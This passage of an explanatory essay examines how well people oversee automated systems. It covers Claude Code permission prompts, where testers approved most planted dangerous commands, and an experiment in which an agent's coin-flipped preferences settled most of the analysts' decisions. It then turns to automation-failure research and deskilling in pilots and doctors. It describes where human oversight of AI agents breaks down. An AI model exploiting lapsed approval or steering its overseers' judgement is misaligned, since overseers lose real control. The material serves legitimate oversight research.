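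Anthropic ran such a test on 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. They stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

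Anthropic adds that the check alone caught 800 and people alone caught 6. Subtraction gives the rest.

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 6 may be the most informative number in the table. The check alone would have stopped 937 of these dangerous commands. Also requiring human approval would have raised that to 943, changing the outcome for about one dangerous command in 175.

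Testers also stopped a smaller share of the commands that the check missed (6 of 116, about 5 percent) than of those it caught (137 of 937, about 15 percent). The commands that the check misses seem to be harder for people to catch too, so a person is a weak backup for the check on those commands. The size of the gap is uncertain because testers stopped only six of the missed commands.

People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 percent early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw one planted command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through faster from the start. Growing inattention is still a plausible explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to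 security warnings the more of them they saw. Fifty prompts isn't extreme, since Anthropic says developers can face dozens or hundreds a day.

Real users might do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own code and risked nothing. A developer has more reason to read a command that could wipe a customer database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

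The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100 percent and be useless, so the 89 percent needs to be read alongside a figure for harmless commands blocked by mistake. Anthropic ran the study on its own product, in support of a change that it also promotes as a way to get more work done.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. But users weren't assigned to a setting at random. Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so the manually approved sessions may have had more to damage.

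### The case that oversight has lapsed

The simplest interpretation is that people have stopped overseeing the agent and the prompts only hid this. The product was at level 5 by default, but a large share of its users weren't using it at that level, because they had found ways to avoid the prompts before the default changed. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission prompts.

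Experience seems to make users more likely to turn on full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Not all of these users have necessarily made a deliberate decision to trust the agent. If a tool offers to stop asking after the tenth "yes", a user who isn't paying attention could permanently turn off the approval prompts.

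Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, which 203 developers completed in August and September 2026, those aware of security or privacy incidents or of worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't. Perhaps heavier users both hear about more incidents and approve actions faster. The survey can't settle this, and it relies on self-reports, but it is independent of Anthropic and covers more than one product.

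### The case that oversight has moved

The same users who approve 97 percent of Claude Code's single actions reject 39 percent of the plans it submits for approval. Some of these rejections may be requests for small changes, and a plan offers more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder. Even so, with a rejection rate this high, people are evidently reading the plans and not just approving them by reflex.

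More experienced users approved more actions automatically, but they also interrupted Claude more often. Anthropic measured interruptions per turn, the period from when Claude starts working to when it stops. New users interrupted in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. In its view, good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

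Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), fits this picture. It used an AI model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run.

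If the consequential decisions are made in planning, a user who approves every permission prompt without reading it could still be directing the agent, much as a homeowner controls the heating by only setting the thermostat.

But the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the old default pushed beginners towards approving each action. The figures are also averages over everyone with a given amount of experience, so they don't show that the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt. The interruption rate is also per turn, and the June study counts about ten actions for each user message, so an interruption in 9 percent of turns would be roughly one for every 110 actions.

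Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. Users gave missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases, and in another 17 percent they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some already had what they needed. Much of the remaining human input came at the agent's request, since Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. A user can steer well by answering good questions, but only on what the agent asks about.

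Oversight could also have moved to the finished code, which many developers review carefully. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 percent of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code catches a badly written function but not a command that deleted data or read a password along the way, because neither has to leave a trace in the code.

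Users can also oversee an agent by setting limits in advance, but the early evidence on this is discouraging. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants who wrote their own policies about consequences blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or relied on automated review. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

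### Who decides the plan?

The claim that people steer at the level of plans needs the same kind of test as the claim that they read permission prompts. Counting the decisions a user appears to make isn't enough.

In 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran such a test (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*), asking 50 professional analysts to study some data and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysts worked with Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

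They went with the agent's option 86 percent of the time. Someone who ignored the agent completely would match it half the time by luck, so a simple model helps to interpret this figure. Suppose the agent's preference settles a share *d* of the decisions and the analyst makes the rest independently. The share of matches is then

*d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.86,

which gives *d* = 0.72. In other words, a coin flip settled nearly three quarters of the analytical decisions.

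The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But by then the earlier decisions had shaped the results. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

Most of the analysts accurately remembered their choices, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Yet when asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Someone reading their explanations would have credited the analysts with decisions that a coin flip had largely determined. The June study's finding that users made 70 percent of planning decisions could similarly be too high, because an AI model reading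 a transcript can identify who stated a decision but not where the idea came from.

The analysts were reasonable to go along with the agent, since both options were defensible and the agent had given good reasons. They might have resisted a bad proposal, as users who reject 39 percent of plans presumably do. The trial is small and also comes from Anthropic researchers, although the company has less to gain from this result than from a favourable comparison with its own check.

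### What the new default changed

Two hypothetical developers used Manual mode until 13 August and let the new default take effect the next day. One had read every command and occasionally refused a bad one. The other had been approving prompts without reading them. Both moved from level 5 to level 7 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, but only the first lost much actual control over the agent.

A single grade for Claude Code would hide differences like this. Wu and colleagues found that the amount of autonomy developers reported giving their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Anthropic similarly treats autonomy as specific to each deployment and dependent on the user's habits as well as the model and the product.

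Replacing human approval with auto mode can also make an agent much safer while making it more autonomous. If the tester study is a fair guide, auto mode lets through about 11 dangerous commands in 100, and a typical user in Manual mode lets through about 86. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid deleted databases should prefer auto mode. But a second AI model decides which commands to stop, so the extra ones it catches do nothing to keep the agent a human-steered tool.

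An agent whose user approves almost everything without reading has effective autonomy over single commands, even in Manual mode (level 5). The same user may still be steering what the agent builds, even in auto mode (level 7). Whether control over commands or over the plan matters more depends on the work. For a hobby website, the plan is nearly all that matters, but on a company's live database, one command can matter more than the whole plan.

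The setting shows only whether the agent has to ask. The two experiments came closer to measuring the person's actual role because they tested whether the person exercised informed judgment. The planted command should have changed the tester's answer, but it usually had no effect. In the other experiment, the coin flip usually determined the analyst's choice, although an informed analyst should have been able to resist its influence.

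## Can people still take over as the level rises?

The experiments with coding agents tested people's judgement while the agent was working normally. People may also have to step in when a machine fails, and most of the scales assume that they can. SAE Level 3, for example, depends on a driver who will take over on request. Only experiments can show how people's ability to take over changes with the level of automation.

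### The jobs that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why taking over is hard, with examples mainly from industrial plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to eliminate them, but will still leave them the tasks nobody knows how to automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

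Taking over requires skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has only been monitoring may have become inexperienced again, and may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own last adjustment. Takeovers also tend to happen when the process is already behaving oddly, so they require more skill than usual.

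An operator taking over also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to respond to an alarm within a minute doesn't have time for that.

Even highly motivated people can monitor a system for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

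Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the person monitoring the computer has "an impossible task". The computer is used because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, with more information and in less time. The operator therefore can't check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to catch the bad ones.

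This objection goes a little too far, since noticing a mistake can be much easier than doing the job. A passenger who can't fly a plane can still notice that it is upside down. But the objection does apply well to bad decisions that look like good ones. Careful checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

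### How a person falls out of the loop

People who have only been monitoring an automated system are less able to notice a failure and take over, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Much of it comes from losing situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

Suppose a tank supplies a factory with 60 litres of water a minute, and its inlet valve can let in up to 100. The tank springs a leak that grows by 2 litres a minute every minute. An operator who controls the valve by hand has to keep opening it further to hold the water level steady, and will probably soon suspect a leak. If an automatic controller opens the valve, the water level stays exactly on target for 20 minutes. By then the leak has reached 40 litres a minute, the valve is fully open, and the tank starts to drain.

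The operator's first problem is less active processing. The operator no longer has to work out how far to open the valve, and so doesn't wonder why it needs opening. The second problem is less feedback, because the controller keeps the water level steady and hides the trend. Bainbridge calls this "camouflage" and recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. The third is misplaced trust. The operator checks less often because the controller has worked for months and earlier checks found nothing.

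As a result, the operator detects the leak late and recovers from it poorly. Someone working by hand might have caught it at 6 litres a minute. By the time the operator takes over from the controller, the leak has reached 40 litres a minute, the valve is at its limit, and the operator doesn't know how long water has been escaping.

A display of the valve's position could have revealed the leak within minutes, without changing what the controller did. Two systems at the same level of automation can therefore differ greatly in how easily their operators can notice a problem and take over.

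### Endsley's two experiments

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice as a human expert would, and then made it fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and how much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from active to passive processing, though they also considered fading skills and poorer feedback.

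In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) used a finer scale, with ten levels that divide four functions between person and computer: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels, and the automation failed several times.

Automating implementation improved performance the most while the automation worked, but people who had no part in implementation recovered worse when it failed. Automating selection lowered people's workload and raised their situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Having the person and the computer generate options together was worse than having either do it alone.

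Automating the choice of actions did not reduce people's awareness in this experiment. Carrying out the actions seems to have mattered more for keeping them in the loop.

### The lumberjack effect

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested the hypothesis that more automation helps while it works and makes things worse when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, calls this the lumberjack effect: "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

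The meta-analysis ranked systems by degree of automation, which combines how many stages of a task are automated and how fully. It used Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, which run from acquiring information to carrying out an action. A system has a higher degree of automation if it automates later stages, or the same stages more fully. This rule can't rank heavy automation of an early stage against light automation of a later one, but none of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

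Each result is a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Take every pair of systems in an experiment. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the more automated system gave the higher result, *D* the number in which it gave the lower one, *t* the number of ties in the results and *N* the total. If no two systems have the same degree of automation, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N*(*N* − *t*)).

Three systems make three pairs. If recovery gets worse at each step, τ is −1. If recovery is the same for the first two systems and worse for the third, two pairs go down and one is tied, so τ = −2/√6, or about −0.82. The meta-analysis counted a difference only if it was statistically significant and recorded all other pairs as ties.

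| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages fit the hypothesis, but results varied a lot between experiments. In five of the nine experiments that measured recovery, it got worse with more automation. Endsley and Kiris's experiment scored −0.84, while Endsley and Kaber's scored about 0.03, so the degree of automation there had almost no overall relation to recovery. Averaging over that experiment's ten levels hides the effect of removing people from implementation.

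### Is there a threshold at choosing the action?

The meta-analysis then separately examined six experiments in which the more automated systems chose actions instead of only analysing information. In those experiments, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with recovery fell to −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people remember what they generate themselves better than what they are given, so choosing each action would keep their understanding of the situation up to date.

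This is the best empirical candidate for a threshold in the research on levels of automation. It also matches the earliest of the four places to draw the line, where the machine rather than the person chooses the action. By this standard, the sepsis system crosses the line when it recommends an antibiotic, even though a doctor still has to order it.

The −0.90 figure rests on thin evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after the automation broke down, with results of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The other seven experiments with a recovery measure average about −0.17, which suggests that crossing the boundary matters. But one of those seven, Endsley and Kiris's, found −0.84, so recovery can get much worse without a system crossing the boundary.

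Endsley and Kaber's result is also hard to reconcile with a threshold at this point. They found that recovery suffered one stage later, at implementation, and that awareness was better when the computer did the selecting.

A rank correlation can't distinguish a threshold from a steady decline. Suppose people take 10, 12 and 14 seconds to recover from the failure of three increasingly automated systems in one experiment, and 10, 12 and 60 seconds in another. If all the differences are significant, both experiments score −1, although only the second shows anything like a threshold.

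The meta-analysis concluded that every increase in automation seems to add some risk to recovery, with no safe amount. It advised keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery matters. The risk also seems to rise faster over one part of the range, but this pattern was looked for only after the main analysis, so it needs confirmation from new experiments designed to test for it.

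### Four studies in nuclear control rooms

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. They had usually learned the task shortly beforehand, so the results may not apply to people who have run a power station for years.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four studies that used nuclear power plant simulators. In one, from 2009, the automation brought a plant from a cold start to 50 percent power while the operators helped it through system failures. The operators weren't used to automation that ran a whole plant, so if high automation puts people out of the loop, it should have done so here. The researchers screened the data for signs of this, such as poor performance or a process expert's judgement that the crew had lost track. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the crew seemed to be in the loop. After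 experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

The second study, from 1998, casts more doubt on the levels themselves. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting from records of what the automatic devices had done. They tried many combinations of counting the devices' activities, adding up how long these lasted and subtracting the manual work. None matched the experts' sorting, and different calculations could produce almost any ranking of the scenarios.

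Some airlines ran into a similar problem, according to an aviation working group cited in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They had based their policies on a strict hierarchy of levels, but pilots turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in different combinations. The airlines dropped the hierarchy and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

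The other two studies compared degrees of automation directly, using software that guides operators through written procedures. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they didn't have to use the software.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) presents the second study, of eight licensed crews, as a test of the lumberjack effect. The crews worked by hand and with three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and automation had no effect on workload or on performance during failures. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying findings from simple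 tasks to complex work.

### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues replied that it was not, and their first objection seems decisive on the question of takeover. The study's "failure" was a plant valve that didn't close. The procedure software kept working, so nobody had to manage without it. More automated help might well make people better at handling a broken valve. To test takeover, the software would have needed to crash or recommend a wrong step.

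Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, respond that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, and discuss three aviation events that challenge the usual definition. In some air accidents, for example, a sensor supplied false data and the automation responded as designed. They have a point, since a pilot would hardly care which component was to blame. But in such an accident the pilots have to overcome automation that is acting wrongly, whereas the software in the nuclear study was still helping.

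The two sides also disagree about what the study measured. In its awareness test, operators had to say which readings were important. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator could know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended the test by saying that it picked up differences between scenarios and had worked well in a teamwork experiment. Neither point shows that the test measures what operators know at the moment something breaks, especially since they took it after the scenario had ended.

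The crews' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect. With more automation, operators reported poorer cooperation with the system and more out-of-the-loop difficulties. These differences were statistically clearer than the rise in awareness. Wickens and colleagues accuse Jamieson and Skraaning of discounting data that didn't suit their argument. That seems fair, although people aren't always good judges of their own involvement. For example, the analysts in Anthropic's coin-flip experiment thought their recommendations were mostly their own.

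The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't have found a trade-off between routine and failure performance. It was small, too. Even if seven of the eight crews had done worse with full automation than by hand, a test that counted only how many crews got worse would give a p-value of 0.07, which researchers usually treat as no effect. The crews faced a stuck valve in every scenario, so after the first one they may have been looking for the next.

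The same weakness affects the wider case against the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning list the four experiments in the meta-analysis that didn't use students, and most of their correlations are zero. But only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured recovery after a breakdown. Another had six participants, and a third had three in each condition. Because the method records every non-significant difference as a tie, a study too small to detect anything will usually score zero.

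In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that workload in a complex control task fell as the level of automation rose, even during disruptions. Performance also varied least between people at the highest level. However, a disruption that the automation helps to manage is different from a breakdown of the automation itself.

Jamieson and Skraaning are right that hardly anyone has tested takeover by experts in realistic conditions. Their studies don't show that experts can take over equally well at higher levels of automation, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open. The laboratory evidence is therefore the best available on takeover, but nobody knows how much worse a licensed crew would get at taking over as the level rises.

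### Where the freed attention goes

The results on awareness may conflict because automation frees some of a person's attention, which the person can use to watch the system or to do something else. The nuclear crews had a single procedure to work through and little else to do, so they may have used the extra attention to follow the plant, whereas someone with a phone might look at that instead.

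*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviewed studies of cars that control only their speed and of cars that also steer. When drivers did other things, their situation awareness was worse with both kinds of automation than in manual driving. According to the review, the two kinds still differ markedly, because a driver whose car controls only the speed has to attend to the road, while a driver whose car also steers can look away.

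Drivers of SAE Level 2 cars are supposed to watch the road, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis, reports that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road and others didn't. The results were also mixed on whether drivers' mental workload differed from that of manual driving. The studies may have given drivers different amounts of temptation to look away, or some drivers may keep watching while others don't.

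The press tends to report individual cases, which show how things go wrong but not how often. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, drawing on a New York Times article from September 2026, describes "automation complacency" among users of Level 2 systems. Kyle Shanahan, the head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years. He bent down to pick up a phone, wrongly believing the system was on, and the car veered into oncoming traffic. The crash left him with broken bones and a concussion.

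The car was at the level where the person does everything, but nobody was driving. The automation was off, so it hadn't failed. Shanahan was used to relying on it, and that habit carried over when the level was lower. A study that compares people at different levels for an hour each would miss this kind of harm.

Another Tesla owner in the article, aged 72, has trouble seeing at night and says the car prevented a collision with a pedestrian. If so, the automation made that trip safer. But the owner was responsible for catching the car's mistakes, and from the start couldn't see well enough at night to do that properly.

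The director of a car-testing firm told the Times that Tesla's system might drive 500 or 1,000 miles before making a mistake. Someone who drives 30 miles a day would then wait between two and five weeks for one. At 60 miles an hour, 1,000 miles takes nearly 17 hours, and Bainbridge thought people could watch a steady gauge for only half an hour. Drivers can probably watch a road for longer because it is more interesting, but each improvement in the system gives them more time to get out of the habit of watching.

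### How many seconds does a driver need?

SAE Level 3 allows drivers to look away, so it doesn't depend on them watching attentively for longer than the half hour people can manage. But when they have to take over, they still face the problem Bainbridge described in control rooms, of having to act before they have had time to work out what is happening.

How serious the problem is depends largely on how much time people have to respond. Bainbridge advised automating the response to any failure that unfolds within seconds. If that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, her advice was not to build the plant. When a process can be left alone for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut the process down. For failures between these extremes, people can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic.

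Suppose five drivers are reading when their Level 3 cars signal them to take over. They need 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12 seconds to look up, understand the traffic and steer safely. With 4 seconds' notice, one of them succeeds. With 8 seconds, three do, and with 15, all five do, although the level of automation is the same in each case.

Each of these drivers has a sharp threshold, because a given amount of notice is either enough or it isn't. But the threshold differs between drivers, and the same driver would need longer at a busy junction or after a nap. An experiment that averages over many drivers and trips would therefore find that the share who can take over changes gradually with the amount of notice, even if every individual takeover had a sharp threshold.

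### A slope, but not along the scale

The evidence best supports the view that, on average, people get gradually worse at recovering from a failure as the degree of automation rises. The decline may be steeper once the machine chooses the actions. It doesn't closely match the numbered levels on any of the scales, and it also depends on which function the person no longer performs, what the displays show, what else the person is doing and how much time there is.

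Another reason not to expect a single point is that how often people have to take over partly determines how much their ability to do so affects outcomes. If *f* is the share of tasks in which the automation fails and *r* is the share of those failures that people recover from, then people prevent *fr* accidents per task and fail to prevent *f*(1 − *r*).

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
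| Failures in 10,000 tasks | 10 | 1 |
| Share that people recover from | 90 percent | 30 percent |
| Accidents prevented by people | 9 | 0.3 |
| Accidents that still happen | 1 | 0.7 |

In this invented example, the newer system is safer even though people have become much worse at taking over from it. People also prevent far fewer accidents, 0.3 instead of 9. Most of that drop would have happened even if they had stayed as skilled, because the newer system leaves only one failure to recover from.

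Nearly all of these experiments test whether a person can do the machine's job by hand, but a person may not need that ability to direct the machine. A driver who couldn't take over at 70 miles an hour might still be able to tell the car to pull in at the next exit. An aircraft in flight can't stop, though, so losing the ability to take over comes much closer to losing control.

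## What happens to human understanding while the level stays the same?

The takeover experiments mostly compared people at different levels of automation over a few hours. In a job, someone may work at one level for years, and their understanding of the work can change a great deal in that time.

### One approver, five years apart

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to propose business loans. A loan officer reads each proposal and approves or rejects it, and the bank lends nothing without the officer's approval. The officer assessed loans by hand for ten years before the system arrived, but hasn't done so since. Each year the system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad. The officer never rejects a good one.

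| | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals the officer rejects | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Bad loans the bank makes | 4 | 16 |
| Approval rate | 98.4 percent | 99.6 percent |
| Sheridan–Verplank level | 5 | 5 |
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | 4, approver | 4, approver |
| SAE level, by analogy | 2 | 2 |

The grades are correct in both years, because the bank still can't lend without the officer's approval. An inspector who read the code, as Cihon and colleagues did, would also find the same approval setting. But the officer's judgement stopped most bad loans in the first year and few in the fifth, so the system has come much closer to effective autonomy.

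As with Claude Code's permission prompts, the problem isn't visible in the approval rate, which rises by only 1.2 percentage points. A manager could easily take this rise as a sign that the system is improving.

### Four kinds of loss

The officer may have lost practised skill, such as the ability to see quickly that the stock figure in a set of accounts is too high. This kind of skill depends on repetition, and approving proposals may not provide enough of it.

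Knowledge of the task can become outdated. The officer might still read accounts well but no longer know what makes a loan risky, because the lending rules have changed or half the applicants are in industries that barely existed when the officer last assessed a loan.

The officer also needs to know how the system behaves. This knowledge often grows with experience, as when the officer learns that the system rates seasonal businesses too favorably. But an update that fixes this weakness and introduces another can immediately make that knowledge obsolete.

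The bank can also run out of people who have learned to assess loans. If it stops training juniors to do this by hand, the officer's eventual replacement will have only approved proposals. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on physicians' expertise, describes accounts in which both trainees and practitioners lose chances to practice a task and be corrected once a machine does it.

All four losses can happen without any change in level. Some frameworks would respond to the update if it made the agent's results worse. *Soei*, for example, takes permissions away from an agent in that case. But the agent's results could stay the same while its mistakes moved to places where the officer doesn't look. Losing the supply of trained people is the hardest to see, because the current officer would still pass a thorough test.

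There is little direct evidence about this last loss. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cites early studies that found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI. Economists have also modelled how automating entry-level tasks could keep juniors from learning skills that people mainly pick up on the job. There could still be enough experts later, though, if firms train the remaining juniors well.

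### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with heavy automation for decades, so they are a good group in which to look for lost skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, with and without various automatic systems. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director shows the pilot which control movements to make.)

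The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills. While arriving at the airport without either aid, they strayed from their assigned course in 1 of 48 assignments and from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48. On autopilot, they strayed from their assigned altitude in 1 of 48, but the level of automation had no statistically significant effect in this phase.

The pilots did worse at navigation. A computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and switches the aircraft to the next leg of the route. Without the computer, 15 of the 16 pilots made at least one significant error. Four read a new altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then didn't descend to it. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where they had to abandon the landing if they couldn't see the runway. None of the 16 practised navigating without the computer in their normal flying.

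Casner and colleagues also secretly turned off the warnings for instrument faults and then introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong. But 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters were working. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times. The pilots therefore found it much easier to notice that something was wrong than to work out what to do about it, and someone who supervises a machine needs to do both.

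The study tested each pilot only once, so it doesn't show that they had been better at these tasks earlier in their careers, but an older experiment makes this likely. In 1971, Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained pilots, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills but got significantly worse at skills such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

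Pilots using the same level of automation also differed from one another. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. Those who more often reported thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following along with the automation may keep a pilot's skills fresh, or weaker pilots may be more easily distracted. Either way, an airline that knew only the level of automation couldn't tell which of its pilots would get lost without the computer.

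### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done with the AI off. The doctors worked without AI in both groups, so the level of automation was the same.

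The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

There are several reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to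 normal after a lucky few months.

A doctor with decades of experience is also unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, they have lost a habit of attention, which might come back quickly.

A later trial fits this explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

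| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

Neither group got significantly worse after losing the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

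However, the trial can't rule out a real loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations after the AI was removed.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection (2025)* covered 4,712 patients over three years at a single centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. It also found no decline in detection in the rooms without AI, although three years of extra experience could have hidden a small loss.

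One of the three colonoscopy studies found a decline and two did not, which doesn't settle the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. None of the three studies covers people who, like the loan officer, stop working unaided altogether for years.

### Learning to code with an assistant

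The pilots and endoscopists had learned their skills before they had much automation to rely on, but people who start with an AI assistant may never learn them.

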